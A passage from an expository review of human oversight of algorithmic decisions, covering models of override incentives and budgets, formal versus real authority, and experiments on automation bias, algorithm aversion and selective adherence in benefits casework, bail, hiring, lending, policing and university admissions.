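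The direction of errors also matters because one kind can be worse than the other. If the lenient caseworker sees only flagged claims, she prevents 35 wrongful suspensions and lets 90 frauds through. Her review does net harm if the two errors are equally bad, but it helps if a wrongful suspension is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an undetected fraud. No formula can determine how much worse it is. An agency can also limit automation to one direction. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers people for injuries, was planning software that could accept claims but would leave any refusal to staff.

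### Mistakes that go against advice

Whether a caseworker acts on a doubt depends partly on what happens to her if she is wrong. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who suffers an extra loss when she departs from a recommendation and the result is bad. In their main example, a judge chooses between jail (the safe option) and release (the risky one). For the caseworker, suspending the benefit is safe and continuing to pay it is risky.

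The reviewer and the agency agree that a wrongful suspension causes a loss of *s* and that paying a fraudulent claim causes a loss of *p*. Without a recommendation, she minimises the expected loss by paying whenever she thinks the chance of fraud is at or below *s*/(*s* + *p*). If the software has recommended suspension, paying a fraudulent claim causes her a further loss of *x*, perhaps through an audit or a reprimand, so she pays only if the chance is at or below *s*/(*s* + *p* + *x*). With *s* and *p* both equal to 1, the threshold is 50%, and setting *x* to 2 lowers it to 25%. She will then suspend a claimant she considers 40% likely to be cheating, although by the agency's own standards she should pay.

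Her records would look like those of someone with automation bias, but she may understand the software perfectly and not trust it too much. Training her to distrust its outputs would not remove the extra cost.

McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons to expect an error to be worse for the decision-maker when it comes from departing from a recommendation. A doctor who departs from recommended practice and harms a patient may find a malpractice suit harder to defend. A judge who follows a mistaken recommendation to jail someone is unlikely to face criticism, because nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released. The effect can also be psychological. People often feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so if they treat the recommended action as their starting point, an error made by departing from it will hurt more than the same error made by following it.

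As the extra cost rises, people follow the advice more often and the quality of their decisions falls or stays the same. Advice can even be worse than none, for example if the extra cost is very high and the software knows much less than the person.

In the main model, a reviewer who is certain of the facts still overrides a bad recommendation because she runs no risk of being wrong. In a variant where every override burdens the reviewer, even a correct one, a caseworker who must write a long justification to clear any flag may suspend a claimant she knows to be honest. An agency that asks for explanations only after an override turns out to be wrong avoids this problem but still discourages overrides in uncertain cases.

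McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing when the system gives advice. It can recommend the safe option less often, or return "don't know" in some cases. They prove that if a neutral answer carries no extra penalty, some way of giving advice produces decisions at least as good as those of either the person or the algorithm alone.

They also consider withholding middling risk scores. One of their examples can be adapted to the benefits office. Suppose the software and the caseworker each have one piece of evidence, scored from 0 to 1, and the chance of fraud is the average of the two scores. The software's evidence is 0.52 and hers is 0.1, so the chance is 31% and she should pay. But the software's score is just high enough to count as advice to suspend, which lowers her threshold for suspending to 25%, so she suspends. She would do so whatever her own evidence was, since even a score of 0 leaves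 a 26% chance. If the system withholds the score, she can assume that the software's evidence is about 0.5. She then puts the chance of fraud at 30% and pays, because there is no advice to lower her threshold.

Withholding scores from a reviewer who faces no extra burden only removes useful information. The proposal also works only if reviewers interpret a missing score correctly and their managers don't blame them for decisions made without one. If the extra burden comes from the agency's own audits, changing the audits to remove it seems simpler than withholding scores.

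### A limited number of overrides

An organisation may instead limit the number of overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a worker who has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period, two households compete for one place in a service. The default rule gives it to the needier household, but the worker can override the rule if the other would benefit more. In the basic version of the model, an override offers a gain in half of the periods and no gain in the rest.

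Suppose a worker has one override to use over two periods, and that overriding brings no gain in half of cases and an average gain of 10 in the other half. If she still has the override in the second period, she has no reason to save it, so she uses it on any gain. Before she sees that period's case, the override is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. In the first period, she should use it if the gain is above 5 and save it if the gain is below 5. At exactly 5, it makes no difference. With more periods and overrides, she compares the present gain with how much more she can expect to gain in the remaining periods if she saves the override than if she uses it now.

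The claimant may therefore not get a correction even though the caseworker has noticed the error, has the facts and is allowed to change the result. If the caseworker has one override left this month and expects worse errors next week, she may let a small wrongful deduction stand.

The paper's main theorem is that adding the same amount to every household's benefit, or multiplying every benefit by the same positive number, does not change how often an ideal worker overrides at any point. The added amount cancels out because she compares two households, and multiplying scales her gains and her threshold equally. In the example, gains averaging 10,000 would produce a threshold of 5,000 and the same choices. A low override rate therefore does not show that little is at stake.

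The shape of the distribution does affect how soon the worker uses her override, because rare large gains make it worth waiting. If every gain is 10, she uses it at the first opportunity, and so has a 50% chance of using it in the first period. If nine gains in ten are 2 and the tenth is 82, the average is still 10 and the threshold still 5, but she has only a 5% chance of using it in the first period.

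Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They relied on professional judgment, so there was no algorithm to override. The researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 household features to predict the usual placement, and counted every departure from its prediction as an override. Some of these overrides may be cases the tree predicted badly, although the main estimates changed little when the researchers varied the tree's size.

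Overrides shifted with capacity. After a week with one standard deviation (4.4) more exits from transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker sent a household to shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade to transitional housing were 10% higher, but that estimate was marginally significant. Pokharel and colleagues treat the capacity results as a consistency check, since any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict something similar.

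The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the US federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months. This early use of overrides fits a model in which the gains are fairly uniform. But Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake could produce the same pattern, for instance if difficult weekend cases wait until Monday. They present the calendar results as descriptive only.

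The estimates by type of override are another reason for caution. Using up the budget in the model corresponds to upgrading a household to scarce housing, but for upgrades alone the Monday difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The calendar effects are clearer for decisions to send households to shelter, which save places in scarce housing. The records also do not measure what a household gained from an override, so they cannot be used to tell whether caseworkers saved their overrides for the right people.

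### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic theory of rubber-stamping. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows too little about the alternatives, reversing it may produce something worse. She does best to approve it as long as their goals are similar enough. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Overload and urgency make this more likely because they leave the boss less time to gather information.

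The caseworker with four minutes per flag is in the boss's position. She has formal authority over the claim, but the people who wrote the software's matching rule have real authority over it. Access to the payroll records and time to read them would increase her real authority, while an override button increases only her formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate under closer supervision has less reason to investigate, because he expects the boss to overrule him. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to an organisation that gives the final say either to an AI system or to a human worker. The AI finds the organisation's best option with some probability, without effort. The worker has to make an effort to find the option she prefers, which may suit the organisation less well. She tries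 less hard as the AI improves, because her findings matter less often. For any given quality of AI, she tries at least as hard when she has the final say as when the AI has it.

To illustrate the effect with their equations, suppose the best option is worth 100 to the organisation and the worker's preferred option is worth 80. The worker values the organisation's choice half as much as her own, and her disutility from effort rises with the square of that effort. If neither she nor the AI finds an option, the organisation gets nothing.

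| AI finds the best option in | Worker finds her option (AI has final say) | Value to the organisation | Worker finds her option (worker has final say) | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 100% | 80.0 | 100% | 80.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 68.8 | 80% | 72.0 |
| 75% | 25% | 80.0 | 63% | 78.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 | 55% | 84.5 |

An AI that succeeds in 40% of cases leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI, whoever has the final say. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, to keep its staff working. It may even want an AI whose choices its workers dislike, so that they make an effort to avoid those choices. These conclusions are based only on the organisation's payoff. If a benefits agency deliberately kept its software unreliable to motivate its caseworkers, claimants could be left without money they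 need for rent.

The basic model also omits the error that matters most to the claimant, which is a wrong answer presented as right. The AI in the model either finds the best option or finds nothing, and the worker substitutes for it when it finds nothing. A caseworker has to catch wrong answers that look right. Reduced effort might do more damage in casework, because the caseworker has no sign that the software has failed.

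### Whether reliable systems are the hardest to supervise

Sterz and colleagues linked automation bias to systems that work well. The "control problem", an idea from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), is the stronger claim that vigilance fails most when a system is usually right but still makes mistakes. People stay alert to a poor system, and a nearly perfect one hardly needs them, so a system between the two is the most dangerous. Supporters of this view conclude that an organisation should generally not use such a system for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a competent person.

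The evidence comes largely from aircraft, ships, cars and industrial plants. People there detect failures more often when the automation is less reliable, and both experts and novices become complacent. Complacency seems to be worse when people have other tasks competing for their attention, as most caseworkers do. But a caseworker examines separate files, whereas a plant operator may watch a display on which almost nothing happens, so the effect may differ in size between the two settings.

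The example from Athey and colleagues' model supports the claim about vigilance, since the worker's effort falls steadily as the AI improves. It does not support the claim that usually reliable systems are the most dangerous, because the organisation does worst when the AI succeeds in around 40% of cases, and does better with a 90% success rate than with no AI. This result could change if the AI's failures were confident errors.

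Suppose software makes 200 errors per 1,000 claims and a caseworker with full authority catches 80% of them. Leaving aside any errors she creates, 40 remain. If a new version makes only 100 errors, more than 40 will remain only if her catch rate falls below 60%. At 70%, she is less vigilant, but only 30 errors remain and claimants are still better off. At 50%, 50 errors remain and claimants are worse off than with the old software. Low vigilance is therefore not enough to show that a reliable system is dangerous, and an agency has to measure how many errors get through.

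A reviewer can also sensibly doubt fewer outputs when the software improves. Ines reduced errors when the software was wrong in 10% of cases but increased them when it was wrong in 2%, so at the lower rate she would need to be more selective about which outputs she doubts. An auditor who saw only her falling override rate might mistake this selectivity for complacency. Planting errors, as the Dutch regulator suggests, would help the auditor distinguish the two because it measures *d* directly. It might also keep Ines alert by making the system seem less reliable than it is.

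### When the designer and the reviewer want different things

All these calculations need an agreed standard for what counts as an error. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the people who choose an algorithm and the people who review its outputs have different goals. An employment service might choose an algorithm that offers more training places to a disadvantaged group. A caseworker may not know about this policy. If she moves places to the applicants most likely to find work, she could defeat the policy even if she is right about each person.

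Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Boston housing dataset and simulated reviewers. Even when reviewers could change only 1% of decisions, many different weightings of two fairness goals could have led to the same decisions. In a second test, simulated local reviewers corrected some decisions to match the recorded outcomes. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but the measure of racial imbalance worsened from 6.65 to 7.99. The dataset is small and nobody reviewed real cases, so the results show only that racial imbalance can worsen even as accuracy improves.

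The designers might respond by limiting overrides, which protects their policy from the caseworker's preferences but also blocks her corrections. McLaughlin and Spiess note that discouraging reviewers from departing from advice can improve decisions, from the designer's point of view, if the reviewer's goals already differ from the designer's. The same pressure to follow the software that makes a caseworker suspend an honest claimant might stop a prejudiced colleague from suspending one when the software recommends payment.

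Designers can also influence reviewers by choosing what to show them. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) models an algorithm that advises a judge, who makes the final decision. If the designer and the judge disagree about the ideal decision, that is enough for the designer to give the judge less detailed information. The model assumes that the algorithm has all the information the judge has, so it leaves out private information such as the caseworker's phone call to the warehouse. But it suggests that a bare "high risk" on her screen could be deliberate. An agency that expects its caseworkers to be too lenient may withhold the reasons for a flag, which would also prevent them from finding the renamed employer.

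## Experiments on reviewers' bias

The calculations above assumed rates at which a caseworker doubts wrong outputs and right ones. Experimenters can measure these rates because they decide beforehand which outputs are wrong. Green relied on such experiments to argue against human oversight policies. Experimenters have found both deference and aversion to algorithms, and the best-known experiment on deference seems at first to contradict the best-known one on aversion.

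### Early experiments on deference and aversion

In a study often cited in discussions of automation bias, Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 undergraduates fly a simple simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

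Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, gave a wrong instruction on another six and handled the remaining 88 correctly.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
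| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions. Students with the aid also missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. Each gave about six fewer correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed, but about 11 more on the other 88. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping only once it failed in about a fifth of events.

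Excessive trust does not explain these errors well. The aid was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, but students estimated only about 81% and 82%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports other explanations from Skitka's team. People save effort where they can, and they work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, even with a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority. In a related trial, nearly all pilots who received a false engine-fire message in a simulator shut down the engine. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Similarly, a caseworker could sincerely tell an auditor that a flag never justifies a suspension, and then suspend a claim because of one.

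Dietvorst and colleagues studied whether people would rather rely on an algorithm or on a person. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants predicted how well past MBA students had done, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. Before the paid round, some participants went through 15 practice cases with the true results and, depending on their group, saw how well their own forecasts had done, how well a statistical model's had done, or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students.

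The model did better than people in all five experiments. In the first, its forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had watched the model make practice forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it beat the human forecasts, although in one of four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

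Participants without practice had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. Watching the model make forecasts lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Watching people make larger mistakes than the model's did not reliably lower confidence in people. In another experiment, participants were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgment the algorithm could replace, a group that could include many caseworkers.

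These participants had to accept or reject the model before seeing what it would predict. A caseworker can accept one flag and reject the next, so her aversion might show up as extra doubt about certain types of flag.

### How a risk score changes a decision

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen had online participants read short profiles of defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score before making their own estimates were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. The score also tended to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones.

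*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), also by Green and Chen, added a lending task and several ways of presenting the score. With every presentation, participants could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. In the terms used earlier, they had trouble keeping *d* high and *f* low at the same time.

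*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), a later experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 lay participants, found that a risk score can change how much risk people consider acceptable. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court but disagree about whether that justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. In the bail task, the score made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans, it made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These changes worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

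The result resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a person who fears blame for departing from advice demands stronger evidence before taking a risk. But these participants faced no reprimand, so showing people a number may be enough to make them weigh one consideration more heavily. An agency that tested only whether its software improved caseworkers' estimates of fraud would not detect this effect.

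### Evidence for selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias and selective adherence. Participants made decisions about teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

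The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, in the sense of special deference to a machine. This is compatible with Skitka's result because Skitka's control group had no adviser, and people could follow algorithms and experts equally but follow both too readily.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the comparison and varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the poor prediction. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when that teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. If that is right, replacing fraud software with tips from an experienced investigator would not remove this bias.

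The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no results for civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants might always have been more careful than other citizens, or might have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

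In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed a system's advice more when it matched rather than contradicted their own professional judgment. They gave 124 officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and asked them to help fence off the area. A mock system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officers made 294 decisions in total, and explaining the recommendation did not change their trust in it.

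An ethnic stereotype, as in the Dutch teacher experiments, is a poor guide to a particular teacher's performance, but a police officer may know something useful about how burglars leave a neighbourhood. Suppose an officer is 80% sure of one route, and a system that is right 70% of the time recommends the other. If their errors are independent, the officer's route still has a 63% chance of being right. The disagreement should then make the officer trust the recommendation less, and ignoring it is sensible. Selten and colleagues point out that officers who keep to their own judgment can correct a faulty system, but that a fair system is then less likely to correct the officers' own bias.

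A high rate of agreement with matching advice is also weak evidence that the advice had any effect. Suppose an agency's software flags a group of claims. Without seeing the flags, a caseworker would suspend 50% of the flagged claims from people with foreign names and 30% of the other flagged claims. Three caseworkers who share these initial rates might react to the flags as follows.

| Reaction to the flags | Suspended: foreign names | Suspended: other names |
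|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 30% |
| Gives them the same weight for everyone | 70% | 50% |
| Follows them selectively | 70% | 30% |

All three caseworkers are prejudiced and agree with the software more often when the claimant has a foreign name, but only the one in the last row shows selective adherence. The agency can identify her only if it knows what she would have decided without a flag.

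### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included a group without advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The researchers used the results to train algorithms to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version used neither gender nor nationality.

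In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair algorithm and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how a person they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic algorithm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

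Despite this warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic algorithm as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the algorithm gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, said overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

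The algorithms had only a small effect on individual choices, but they changed the outcomes for groups. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair algorithm this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men. The generic algorithm also led them to discriminate against Italians. Small effects on individual choices can change the outcome for a whole group if they all go in the same direction. An agency whose caseworkers constantly reject its software's advice might therefore wrongly conclude that any prejudice in the software is harmless.

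Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair algorithm to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. But their own test gives little support for selective adherence. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but this preference had the same influence whether they used the fair algorithm, the generic one or none. They behaved most like the caseworker who gives flags the same weight for everyone. Her prejudice and the software's advice both affect the result, but neither changes the other's effect.

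The professionals also had some financial reason to accept discrimination. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the algorithm's measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%, although the researchers caution that they had no separate test data and may have overestimated how well the models would do on new applicants. In later interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the algorithm, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Some of a reviewer's apparent bias may come from what she thinks her employer wants.

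People followed biased advice far more closely in an American hiring experiment, reported by Wilson, Sim and colleagues in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 online participants. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Names and memberships of student and ethnic organisations signalled race. The researchers used ratings from 40 other people to choose four work histories of similar quality for each job.

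The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For "moderate" bias, they copied how often three real language models preferred white candidates when ranking résumés, or reversed those rates. For "severe" bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one side of the comparison and neither from the other. Participants had to pick three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate chose two from one side and one from the other. The results for highly paid jobs were as follows.

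| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing both white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues found no sign that participants resisted advice that contradicted stereotypes. When the system severely favoured white candidates for these jobs, 90% of choices went to the group it favoured, compared with 91% when it severely favoured non-white candidates. Participants' unconscious associations between race and status, their stated beliefs about race and their hiring experience did not help predict their choices. This is evidence against selective adherence, at least where people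 have no strong view of the candidates.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the advice only broke a tie. The 90% figure therefore does not show that people will reject a better candidate because a computer tells them to. Following the advice is still discrimination, because one group repeatedly loses interviews, but a person who does so ignores much less evidence than Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges in front of them. The system also never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded the 15% of decisions in which participants chose that person.

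In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Even obvious bias seems to have had a limited effect, since participants still followed the most extreme recommendations in about nine in ten choices. But each participant saw severe bias in only one decision, and someone who watched the same system pass over every Black applicant for a month might react differently.

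Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it influenced them. When the system severely favoured the other candidates, even participants who called its advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both white candidates for a highly paid job. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. It is consistent with the behaviour of the pilots who knew that a fire message was not enough reason to shut down an engine but did so anyway.

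### Why people both defer and resist

In the hiring experiments, Americans followed the advice about 90% of the time and Europeans about 55%, but the experiments differed in too many ways for anyone to be certain why. The Americans were members of the public who received no explanation of the recommendations and didn't know that the study concerned bias. The Europeans worked in the field, saw how the algorithm graded each characteristic, and earned more if they chose well.

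Whether reviewers already had their own view seems especially important. Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer any of the four qualified candidates. The European professionals had just stated which characteristics they valued, and the applicants differed on several of them. The Dutch police officers also had their own view. People apparently rely on advice when they would otherwise be guessing, but resist it when they already have an answer. The students in the simulator could have found the answer on their gauges, but they had to look for it while steering, and having the aid gave them a reason not to look.

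Reviewers' bias also depends on whether they have seen the algorithm make errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every practice forecast, so they learned when the model was wrong. The participants in the hiring experiments got no such feedback. A caseworker's feedback is likely to be uneven. She may hear about a wrongful suspension if the claimant appeals, but she will seldom learn that a claim she passed was fraudulent. She could therefore become averse to flags while remaining complacent about unflagged claims.

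This is discouraging for the claimant whose employer changed its name. Her caseworker probably has no opinion about her before the flag arrives, and "two employers" looks like an ordinary reason for suspicion. Unless the caseworker has recently seen the same mistake, she is in the position where people most readily follow advice.

The word "deference" also covers several comparisons. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert, and Wilson and colleagues compared biased recommendations with neutral ones or none. A caseworker could make more errors with software than without it, treat its advice just as she would treat a colleague's opinion, and change her decisions when its recommendations are biased. The same behaviour would count as automation bias in the first comparison but not in the second.

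### What the experiments leave unknown

Little depended on the decisions in these experiments. Wilson's participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and the students in the simulator took part for course credit. Dietvorst and colleagues and Gaudeul and colleagues paid for good results, but only a few dollars or euros. Participants' decisions could not leave a claimant without rent money, and they had no manager who would ask why they had departed from the score.

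Decisions in experiments have no real consequences, and it is hard to know whether this makes the results exaggerate or understate deference to algorithms. People may check advice less carefully when a mistake would hurt nobody, in which case experiments exaggerate deference. But a real caseworker can get into trouble for dismissing a flag that turns out to be right, and if that pressure is strong, experiments understate deference. Both effects could occur in the same office.

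Hypothetical cases also remove the reviewer's main advantage, the ability to seek more information. Participants had only the material the researchers gave them and could not telephone an employer or ask a claimant to explain a payslip. The experiments therefore show much more about whether people notice errors on a screen than about what they achieve when they have time to investigate. A session of about an hour cannot show how a caseworker behaves after six months of flags, when they may have learned the system's weak points or stopped looking for them.

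Using professionals solves only some of these problems. On selective adherence, the Dutch civil servants' results differed from the citizens', which is a reason not to generalise from online volunteers. But the civil servants were still answering a questionnaire, and they may be more careful about discrimination there than when they are tired after a long day of casework.

Researchers can also study people at their normal work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines gender fairness at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at an algorithm's list of recommended candidates before searching for more themselves. The researchers can compare the algorithm's list, the recruiters' assessment of it and recruitment without it. But they did not assign jobs to one method or the other. If recruiters use the list mainly when a job is hard to fill, for example, a difference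 in fairness could come from the type of job.

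## Experiments on information, understanding and the power to choose

Other experimenters vary the point at which reviewers see an output, what reviewers know about the system, or which options they can select. Some test remedies that regulators already recommend, such as asking reviewers to decide a case before they look at the output.

### Judging a case before seeing the output

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this advice on 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with witness testimonies that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case. Its ratings fitted the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed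 it before giving their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But the people who judged first lost most of this advantage once they saw the wrong rating. In their final verdict, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group when they confirmed or changed the rating, a difference that could be due to chance.

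Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the AI's wrong rating, 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". An auditor who counted only how often people accept the output would have classed those 67 as resisting the error, although they didn't correct it. A caseworker who doubts a flag might compromise in a similar way, by reducing a payment instead of stopping it.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer testimonies, had much the same result. People who judged the cases before seeing the AI's ratings were closer to the testimonies, but once both groups had seen the AI's wrong ratings for three cases, only about 30% of each group got all three right.

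Agudo and colleagues also describe Green and Chen's 2019 bail experiment, in which participants were most accurate when they estimated the risk both before and after seeing the score. The two results are compatible because Agudo's comparison covers cases where the AI was wrong, while in a realistic mixture of right and wrong scores, people may gain more from the right ones than they lose from the wrong ones.

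Reviewers who judge first therefore form a better opinion, but they may abandon it after seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and having someone else settle disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a similar procedure, in which a person and an AI judge separately and another person breaks any tie, and reports higher accuracy than when people receive AI advice. To see why this can work, suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right in 80% of cases, each person is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. The AI and the first person agree on the right answer in 56% of cases. They disagree in 38%, and the tie-breaker gets 70% of those right, which brings overall accuracy to about 83%. The gain shrinks if all three make the same errors, for example because of a misleading payroll entry.

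### Using facts that the algorithm lacks

Workers who have information the algorithm lacks may still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong find that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something useful.

Suppose software predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager guesses 60, because she knows that the organisers have cancelled a local festival that usually accounts for 40 sales. She splits the difference and orders 80, which is 20 too many. The next month, the software again predicts 100 and she again guesses 60, but she has no special knowledge this time. She orders 80 again, and if the software is right, she is 20 short. She should have used her own guess in the first month and the software's prediction in the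 second.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants the algorithm's input data but not how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which reduced error by 34%.

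What a caseworker learns by phoning the warehouse is like the news of the cancelled festival. If she simply weighs it alongside the risk score, she may reduce the suspension when she should cancel it. She could better judge how much the call matters if she knew that the software compares company names and has no record of name changes. This is general knowledge about the system, so the experiment supports a remedy for limited understanding, at least in forecasting tasks where nobody's income depends on the answer.

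Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found related mistakes among radiologists, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and overlooked the correlation between the two. Two opinions based on the same image provide less evidence than two independent ones. Similarly, a caseworker who reads "two employers" in the payroll list has not confirmed a flag that the software derived from that list. The economists conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

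### Two scores for the same applicant

Changing the score that admissions officers saw had little visible effect in a real admissions process. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment at a selective US university. They trained two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. A random draw determined which model's score the officers saw for each application.

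Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, admission was 0.42 percentage points more likely when officers saw the higher one, a difference that could be due to chance. Wider gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects. If the officers had simply followed the score they saw, the effect should have been obvious.

Officers admitted about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower of the two scores. The experiment rules out effects larger than roughly one percentage point, so the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chance of admission from 4% to 5%, an increase of a quarter.

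Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them as a rough guide and gave no weight to small differences. The university presented the score as an aid for deciding which applications needed attention, never as a recommendation. A caseworker whose screen recommends suspension has less reason to form her own view. The university's officers were also experienced and had recommendation letters that the models lacked. Their steadiness does not show that they were right, since selective admissions have no agreed correct answer.

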